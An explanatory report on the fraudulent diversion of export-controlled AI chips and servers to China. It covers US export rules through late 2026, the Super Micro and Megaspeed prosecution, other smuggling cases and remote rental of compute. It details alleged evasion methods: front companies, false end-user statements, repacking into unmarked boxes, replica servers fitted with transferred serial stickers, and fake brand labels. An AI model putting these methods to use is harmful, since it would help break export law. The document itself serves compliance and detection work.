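# Fraud and Illegal Diversion of AI Computing Hardware: How It Happens, How It Is Detected and Who Must Report It

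## AI computing hardware and the rules on where it may go

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors that only a few firms can design. Since October 2022 the United States has limited where the most powerful of these processors may go, with China as the main target. Some reach Chinese buyers anyway, through front companies and false paperwork. This is called diversion, which means moving a controlled product, or access to it, to a place, user or use that the rules or the licence do not allow. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that such smuggling is happening.

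### From chip designer to data centre

An AI chip is a processor for data centres that trains or runs AI models. Nvidia designs most of them, AMD is its main American rival, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips for both. Two Nvidia generations matter for the rules, an older one that includes the H200 and a newer one, Blackwell, that includes the B200.

AI chips are of little use alone, so server builders mount them, often eight at a time, in a server. A server is a computer with its own ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and network ports. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms and sells for several hundred thousand dollars. Data-centre operators wire servers together into a cluster so that hundreds or many thousands of chips can work on one model. The owner can use the resulting computing power, called compute, or rent it out.

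AI hardware can pass through several companies before it reaches the end customer, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and the rest buy through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the end customer. They sell to resellers, which are mostly small firms and operate all over the world.

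Nvidia knows less about where its chips are after each sale. It knows which server builder or distributor bought a chip, but when a foreign reseller sells the machine containing it, the reseller keeps the record of that sale. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracking chips beyond this point may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and possibly inspections abroad. They consider it infeasible to trace the full paper trail of every chip.

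Nvidia and the server builders are not legally responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. "Knowledge" covers more than certainty. A seller that sees a red flag, meaning a suspicious fact about the transaction, must ask further questions, and it may not avoid information to protect itself. The foreign reseller is itself liable under US law, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", but enforcing the law against it can be difficult.

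### What the regulations control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Each controlled product has a classification number. The two that matter for AI hardware are 3A090, which covers the chips, and 4A090, which covers computers that contain them, so a chip stays controlled when it is built into a server. The EAR also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology.

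The regulations measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia lists the H200 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The B200's TPP is about 36,000.

Three kinds of transaction can require a licence from BIS. An export sends the product out of the United States. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the end user or end use within a single foreign country, so an owner can break the rules without moving a server. BIS reviews licence applications under stated policies. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. The strictest treatment applies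 to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### How the rules changed, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Those controls depended on both a chip's processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. The October 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test, which brought those versions under the controls. From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement also depended on where the buyer was headquartered, so sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country needed a licence too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing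 system with tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on H200-class chips for China. The May 2025 announcement had left exporters unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did, because the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule. The latest change, in November 2026, extended the controls to large-scale remote access and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

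### The rules in December 2026

| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips, exported from the United States to a user in China or Macau | Licence; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Blackwell-class chips to China or Macau | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Either class, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, operating elsewhere | Licence; presumption of denial |
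| Either class, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the seller reports the transaction |
| Either class, to a data centre anywhere that will supply large amounts of compute to companies from D:5 or Macau | Licence; case-by-case review |
| Either class, to an ordinary buyer in, say, Germany | No licence on account of the destination |

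The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the limits that separate the H200 from Blackwell. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if it is already on sale in the United States, its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200 does not.

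The exporter then has to certify that several conditions are met. Sales to China must not delay American orders or use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve American customers, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory headquartered in the US must test a sample of each batch in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that no prohibited party gets remote access, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

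This opening is narrow. It covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first, and re-exports still face a presumption of denial. As a result, a Chinese company has a better chance of licensing H200s for Shanghai than for its own data centre in Frankfurt. The opening may also have little practical effect for now, because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Faisal.

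### The interim final rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and is open to comment afterwards. It took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau's press notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", but it covers the same chips.

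Its main novelty concerns rented compute. Until November, BIS had held that supplying computing power remotely was not subject to the EAR. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. That is about 760 H200s (95 eight-chip servers) or about 330 B200s, a small cluster by the standards of leading AI developers. Networked sites that operate as one count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit simply by spreading the chips across them.

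The owner or operator of a data centre also needs a licence if the centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social media, are exempt.

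Under the second change, BIS now requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there. It also restored earlier licence requirements for two further country groups, which include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can keep receiving chips subject to reporting, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence.

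Two further changes matter less for diversion. The rule gives chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a design from certain foreign customers falls outside the controls. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule also ended its control on AI model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

These rules are regulations, so the executive branch can change them quickly. BIS moved the H200 out of the presumption of denial in January without advance notice or public comment, and it could do the same for Blackwell. The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress led by Senator Jim Banks, would limit that freedom by adding a licence requirement to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that gives BIS its powers.

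A July 2026 release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), reprinted by the Indiana radio station WBIW as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describes the version of the act in the Senate's defence bill. That version would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. Before licensing weaker ones, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, divert manufacturing capacity, break existing controls on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. The bill would also end blanket approvals. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence. Faisal describes the December version as going further, with new language on remote access to overseas data centres and a 30-day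 window in which Congress could block licences.

The bill has not become law. It is part of the annual defence bill, the U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose House text is dated 8 December 2026. The same package contains the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after export, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Passage looks likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. However, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying chips, passed the Senate in 2025 and was then dropped from the final defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

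### What is and is not diversion

Resale is an ordinary part of the trade. A German distributor that sells servers to a German university needs no licence, even if Nvidia never learns where they went. If a reseller in Kuala Lumpur promises that the servers will stay in Malaysia and then sends them to China without a licence, that is diversion by unlicensed re-export. It is also diversion if the servers stay in Kuala Lumpur but the reseller quietly hands them to a Chinese company's subsidiary. Chips that enter China lawfully can also be diverted, for example if a licensed recipient of H200s opens them to users whom the licence excludes.

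Whether a data centre needs a licence to rent out chips depends on how much computing power it rents. Renting a total of 500 H200s to Chinese companies, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 million, falls under the November threshold. It is lawful unless another prohibition applies, for instance because the customer is on a US blacklist. Renting them 1,000 H200s requires a licence.

Ordinary fraud differs from an export violation, though one scheme can involve both. A dealer who takes a deposit for B200 servers that do not exist has cheated the buyer, and a customer who resells machines in breach of a purchase contract has wronged the seller, but neither has necessarily broken an export rule. A front company, which buys in its own name while hiding the real customer, usually has to lie to the seller to divert the goods. The seller may be a victim, a careless participant or an accomplice.

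### The case for restricting compute, and the case against

US officials argue that rivals need advanced chips to train and run advanced models, which have military and intelligence uses. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the development of more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Chips are also easier to control than software or know-how because they are physical objects that very few factories can make. FDD Action, which supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, adds a commercial argument that American firms should not have to wait behind customers in countries of concern when compute is scarce.

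Opponents make several arguments. Beijing says the curbs threaten global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* when the three bills entered the defence package in July. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argues that they hand the Chinese market to local chipmakers and give those firms a reason to catch up, while American companies lose revenue that would have paid for research. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it could still be right. The company's public position may also have shifted, since Banks remarked at the December hearing that Huang now said he supported the bill. Cloud companies and allied governments object more to the burden on buyers who have nothing to do with China, and the five countries that came under licensing in November have new reason to object.

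Some critics think the current policy is too loose. Lawfare cites one of them, McGuire, who argues that the January safeguards will not keep H200s from China's military or stop its AI industry from closing the gap, and that the only sensible policy is to export no AI chips to China. He and Huang disagree mainly about how soon Chinese factories could replace the chips that American firms withhold. If they could do so within a few years, the controls delay China only briefly and have large drawbacks. If it would take much longer, each diverted cluster gives a Chinese developer compute that it could not easily have got at home.

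## How restricted servers are bought and shipped through front companies

A Chinese buyer that cannot get a licence needs another company to order the servers, and that company needs a believable reason to want them. The false paperwork and staged inspections that follow are meant to keep that reason believable. The most detailed public account of this practice comes from *United States v. Liaw*, a criminal case in New York that prosecutors brought in March 2026 and widened on 8 December.

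### The case against Liaw, Chang and Shao

In March, U.S. prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to unlawfully divert U.S. AI technology. Liaw co-founded the Californian server builder Super Micro in 1993 and joined its board in 2023. Chang managed sales at its Taiwan office, and Sun was a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes each step of the alleged scheme. Prosecutors did not name the server builder, but The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) identifies it as Super Micro.

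The superseding indictment, which replaces the March one, adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who allegedly obtained servers for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Liaw, Chang and Shao each face one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, one of conspiring to smuggle goods and one of conspiring to defraud the United States. The first carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five each. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, Megaspeed or Nvidia, and their claims about the three men remain allegations.

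Sun, by contrast, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. Three match the March charges and the fourth is conspiracy to obstruct justice. He pleaded under a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The plea settles Sun's guilt and makes the account of the steps he took part in more credible, but it does not prove what Liaw, Chang or Shao knew or did.

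The March release gives about $2.5 billion as the value of one Southeast Asian company's purchases from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. It ties a smaller sum, at least $510 million, to shipments to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports usually give $2.5 billion as the value of the servers diverted, and The Straits Times reports that the new indictment describes a scheme to divert more than that amount. If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, $2.5 billion buys roughly 5,000 to 8,000 servers, or 40,000 to 67,000 chips.

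### The hidden customer

The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne. The US tightened its chip export controls that month, though the timing may be a coincidence. The indictment covers servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. Sending any of these servers to China required a licence, and prosecutors say neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever had one.

Brokers who worked closely with Liaw and Chang brought Super Micro demand from their customers in China. The December charges allege that these customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Inquisitr's newsroom produced the article with AI tools from the indictment and agency reports.

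An honest seller can notice very little at this stage, because the real customer never contacts it. This case differs because two of the seller's own managers allegedly knew. Prosecutors say the conspirators used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep the truth from Super Micro's compliance staff. According to the indictment, as quoted by Inquisitr, Liaw thanked Shao "for bringing big business" in a message from around 1 April 2025.

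The Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so their inquiry began before the large shipments of spring 2025. They may not have known about these orders at the time.

### The front company

Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if the company would use them itself. The March release does not name Company-1 or mention Shao or Megaspeed.

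The choice of region made the order easier. Until November 2026, an ordinary company in Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore or Indonesia could buy these servers without a US licence. If Company-1 was in one of those countries, nobody had to apply to BIS, so BIS officials had no occasion to ask about the buyer before the servers shipped.

Super Micro could have examined the size of the orders. An eight-chip H100 server draws about ten kilowatts at full load, so 5,000 to 8,000 of them need 50 to 80 megawatts before cooling. A data centre that large needs a site and a grid connection, and usually has a public construction record. A seller could ask which building would supply the power, then check with the operator or the utility. A buyer that had only rented a warehouse would have struggled to name one.

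Shao allegedly used his own companies in a similar way. Attorney General Todd Blanche said they were a front to conceal that Shao's orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The seller's best chance of detecting this was to find out who owned the company that placed the order. If it had a Chinese parent, the headquarters requirement would have barred an unlicensed sale, even if the seller knew nothing about Megaspeed.

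### The false end-user statement

Before a sale like this, the seller normally asks for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the product, where and for what purpose, usually with a promise not to pass it on. The statement protects the public, but also the seller, because a company that relied on a plausible statement and saw no red flags can argue that it had no "knowledge" of a diversion.

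The defendants and executives at Company-1 allegedly prepared false records and sent false messages to make it appear that Company-1 was the end user. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they did this to get Super Micro's internal approval to allocate the servers. The scheme therefore had to deceive the compliance staff at Liaw's own company first. A co-founder can vouch for a customer and is likely to know which questions the staff will ask.

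Super Micro says that it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025, but prosecutors allege that Liaw kept working with Shao to obtain servers for Megaspeed. According to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, Sun reminded Liaw that Super Micro did not sell to Megaspeed, which would have failed its compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

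Japan is a close US ally, and an ordinary buyer there needs no licence for these servers. At the prices above, the order would have been worth at least $300 million. Compliance staff would have seen an unusually large order from a Japanese customer. A broker can return with another company after one is blocked. Staff would have had a reason to connect this order with Megaspeed only if Super Micro recorded who had introduced each order and compared those names with the customers it had turned away.

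Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. In August 2026 it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, as Constantin reported. Even if that is true, the company could still be criminally liable, because US law can hold a company responsible for what employees do in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, including when they break its policies. Prosecutors have so far treated Super Micro's compliance team as a target of the deception.

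### Financing

Few companies can pay several hundred million dollars for servers they do not intend to use, so front companies need outside financing. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipments to China. According to The Straits Times' account of the indictment, he is the chief executive and owner of a Chinese electronics company with links to Megaspeed and the Chinese military. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), citing the Justice Department's announcement, reports that one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

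If a front company pays from its own account, the bank transfer matches the invoice, and the seller does not see the earlier transfers from China to the front company. Payment is more suspicious when a third party makes it or a small company offers the full price in advance. A seller can also ask a new customer for its financial statements and the source of its funds. If Super Micro had learned that a supplier to Chinese missile programmes was paying, it would have had to stop the sale, because the EAR separately restrict sales to military users in China.

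The front company's bank is better placed, since it can see money arrive from China and leave for a server builder within days. However, it may not know that the goods are export-controlled, or that the company has told its supplier that no Chinese customer is involved.

### Delivery, repacking and onward shipment

Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Up to this point the shipping records could be accurate, and the seller would have received proof that the servers had reached the agreed address. The stop in Taiwan also made the route harder for US authorities to follow, because a US export record may cover only the first leg, while Taiwanese customs hold the record of the second.

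Company-1, in consultation with the defendants, then allegedly had a logistics firm move the servers from Super Micro's packaging into unmarked boxes. The boxes went on to China. The unlicensed re-export takes place at this step, and neither Super Micro nor a US official has to be present.

The shipments are small for the amount of money involved. At the same prices, $510 million buys between 1,000 and 1,700 servers. At somewhat over 100 kilograms each, they weigh between 100 and 200 tonnes in total, which one or two large cargo aircraft can carry. Customs officers in the transit country could have noticed that a shipment of servers came in and that boxes of about the same number and weight went out soon afterwards. They would have needed to compare the two records and know that the United States cared where the goods went. The logistics firm was best placed to notice, because its workers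 handled the machines and knew the next address.

Super Micro might have seen signs of diversion later, in its support requests. Owners of new servers usually need firmware updates, spare parts and repairs, so it is odd if thousands of machines never generate a request, or if requests come from a country where the servers aren't supposed to be. Neither sign proves diversion, since a customer may buy support elsewhere or keep the machines in storage, as Company-1 claimed to be doing.

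### Replica servers and copied labels

A company that says its servers are in storage must be able to show them to auditors. In August 2025 Super Micro audited Company-1's stock. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the real servers had already gone to China, and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. The Department has published photographs of some of the dummies in a warehouse that Company-1 rented.

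The conspirators allegedly reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker unpacked the replicas in the warehouse. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes, then repacked everything in Super Micro packaging. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne dates this staging to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Sun's guilty plea makes this one of the better-supported parts of the case.

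The trick works because inspectors usually check stock by comparing the serial numbers on the seller's invoices with the stickers on the machines. A replica with the right sticker passes as long as nobody switches it on, opens the case or reads the identity that the manufacturer has stored in the hardware. Even a basic test of a few machines, chosen at random, would have risked exposing the scheme.

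The replicas also show how much the conspirators stood to gain. Making, transporting and storing thousands of convincing server cases costs money, and each person who handles them is a potential witness. That expense makes sense only if passing the audit allows the orders to continue. In July 2025, a month before the audit, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 new Nvidia servers quickly to "catch up the early market share", according to Inquisitr. Those servers alone would have cost between $75 million and $130 million.

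The March release does not explain what first made investigators suspicious. The evidence it describes is mostly messages, camera footage and photographs. Prosecutors can use these to prove what happened, but a seller deciding whether to accept an order would not have had most of them.

### How Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after Super Micro's block. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee at the hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had blacklisted the company because Megaspeed would not open some boxes, according to a *Fortune* report linked in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

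This was a sensible reason to stop selling. A customer that refuses to open a box may be hiding that it is empty or holds a replica. The customer may also have an innocent reason, but the supplier does not need to know which before it declines the next order. Declining orders ends direct sales, but it does not show where the hardware already delivered has gone. It also does not stop a blacklisted company from ordering through someone else, which prosecutors say Liaw and Shao arranged after Super Micro's block.

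Huang's testimony and the indictment differ on what happened to Megaspeed's servers. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang acknowledged that smuggling happens but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. He also said Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Five days later, prosecutors alleged that the defendants had diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls.

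The two positions are compatible if Nvidia did not know. Huang argued that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". That roughly matches the alleged chain, in which Nvidia sold chips to Super Micro, Super Micro sold servers to Company-1, and Company-1 passed them to buyers in China. But prosecutors allege that two of the organisers were inside Super Micro, Nvidia's direct customer, which is closer to Nvidia than Huang's phrase suggests.

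Government letters may clarify what Nvidia knew. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's correspondence with the company, which would show what officials told it about Megaspeed, according to Gioino (2026) in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*. Nvidia has meanwhile delayed its quarterly financial report, telling the Securities and Exchange Commission that it was examining possible export control violations and reviewing its disclosures after the hearings.

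Jensen Huang also had a conflict of interest. He has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), who led Megaspeed until 2025, and he testified that it continued after Nvidia blacklisted the company. Some US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The indictment does not name her or allege wrongdoing by her, and the charges do not accuse Jensen Huang of any part in the scheme. The conflict matters for compliance because Nvidia's staff had to decide whether to trust a large customer while their chief executive was close to the person who ran it. Nvidia eventually cut Megaspeed off, but the published testimony does not show whether the relationship delayed that decision.

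### Other American cases since 2025

Other prosecutions involve less money and, mostly, simpler methods. The table compares three of them, using what prosecutors said when they announced the cases.

| Case | Hardware | Route | Cover story | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, counting attempted exports, from October 2024 to May 2025 | From US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | Buyers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand; ordinary computer parts on the shipping papers | Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors announced charges against two other men that December |
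| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips sent; ten computers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips stopped | Through Malaysia and Thailand | A Florida company as the buyer; false destinations on the papers | Prosecutors charged four men in November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | At least 20 shipments, some with H100 chips, between October 2022 and July 2025 | Through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Customers in Southeast Asia | Prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 |

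In the Texas case that the Justice Department called Operation Gatekeeper, workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company, "Sandkyan", before the chips left the United States. A customs officer who opened a box would have found a product with an unfamiliar brand and matching paperwork. After federal agents detained some of the hardware before it could leave, one defendant allegedly discussed what story his company could tell the authorities to get it back. Agents seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash. Hsu and Hao Global had also received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. A bank is likely to see evidence of this kind before a chip seller does.

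In the Florida case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that prosecutors say never dealt in property despite its name. It allegedly bought AI chips through an electronics business in Alabama and exported them in four batches. Two batches reached China, and law enforcement stopped the other two. The conspirators allegedly received about $3.9 million from China. An estate agent buying AI chips should be an obvious red flag to a reseller, but prosecutors charged this reseller's owner as a member of the conspiracy.

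The founders of ALX Solutions set up the company in California shortly after the first chip controls of October 2022. One invoice, for more than $28 million, listed a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and found that the customer did not exist at the listed address. ALX received no payments from the companies it was supposedly shipping to, but it did receive payments from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. When agents searched the office in 2025 and seized the two defendants' phones, they found messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

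Fewer details are public about two other cases. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors allege that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. Constantin noted that, around the start of October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, a Californian, with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. If they prove that figure, his case will be larger than Operation Gatekeeper but far smaller than the alleged purchases by Company-1.

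### What the cases have in common

All of these schemes depend on lying about who will use the hardware. The fronts range from a supposed property company to a Southeast Asian business that could plausibly place orders worth billions. Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore are recurring transit points, which is consistent with BIS's decision in November 2026 to require licences there. Smugglers can also mislabel chips and ship them directly from the United States to China, as Operation Gatekeeper showed, and licensing in Southeast Asia does not affect those shipments.

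Larger schemes seem to have relied more on help from within the trade. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of a server builder in New York and a hardware reseller in the Florida case. If they are right, better forms and more careful questions would have been of limited help, because some of the people responsible for acting on the answers already knew they were false. Records that sales employees cannot alter, such as bank transfers, foreign customs data and hardware identifiers, would have been more useful.

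These conclusions are based only on schemes that investigators found, so the sample is skewed. The cases also lean towards people and companies within reach of American courts and conspirators who left messages on phones that agents could search. A group would be less likely to appear if it bought from a foreign reseller and kept its money and staff outside the United States, or if it diverted only a few servers at a time. If prosecutors' allegations hold up, diversion worth hundreds of millions of dollars is possible, but researchers have to estimate the total by other means. The cases may also make smugglers look more careless than they generally are, because careless ones are easier to catch.

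## Obtaining restricted computing power without moving the chips

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them to China. It rents servers in a country where the chips are legally allowed, uploads its code and data over the internet, and downloads the result. A trained model is a file, and even a very large one fits on a few hard drives. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and physically having them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). He is mostly right about training models, but Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, still need the chip to be physically present. The owner of rented servers can also cut off a customer's access, which nobody can do with a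 smuggled server.

The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent is very uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips) and thought the low end more likely. King estimated the high figure, which covers the entire rental market, by starting with the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025 and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that rent nothing out, and capacity reserved by American AI developers. The low figure comes from rentals that journalists have reported. Even the low figure would raise the compute available to Chinese companies by more than 60%, and it is many times the alleged purchases in the Super Micro case.

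### Ways to rent

The simplest way is to rent openly from a neocloud, a company whose main business is buying AI chips and renting out their computing power. Tan reports that Chinese customers hold five- to seven-year reservations on much of the capacity coming to Southeast Asia, so a customer may pay for most of a cluster's useful life without owning it.

A company can also rent chips through an overseas subsidiary. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, got access to more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway this way, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, signed the contract with the British neocloud Nscale and supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document listed Spring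 only as a significant customer. Renting through a subsidiary is ordinary business practice, but readers of the filings would have had to look up who owned Spring.

A front company goes further and hides the connection. TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech*, citing the Financial Times, described blacklisted Chinese AI groups that gained access to American chips through intermediaries. Until November 2026, most other Chinese companies had little legal reason to hide, because renting was lawful. They have more reason now because the November rule requires a licence for large rentals, and Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners abroad to meet a 51% non-Chinese quota, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A provider close to either limit benefits if a Chinese tenant appears to be Singaporean or Japanese.

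Chinese companies can also rent chips inside the United States. These rentals make up about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips, according to a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, cited by Rogelberg. ByteDance accounts for most of this, and the center expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%, rather than a Chinese AI lab. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

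### What is lawful

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that BIS reaffirmed in 2014 that remote rental fell outside the EAR, and held that position until November 2026. On this view, there is no export because the customer never receives the chip. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still working out how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

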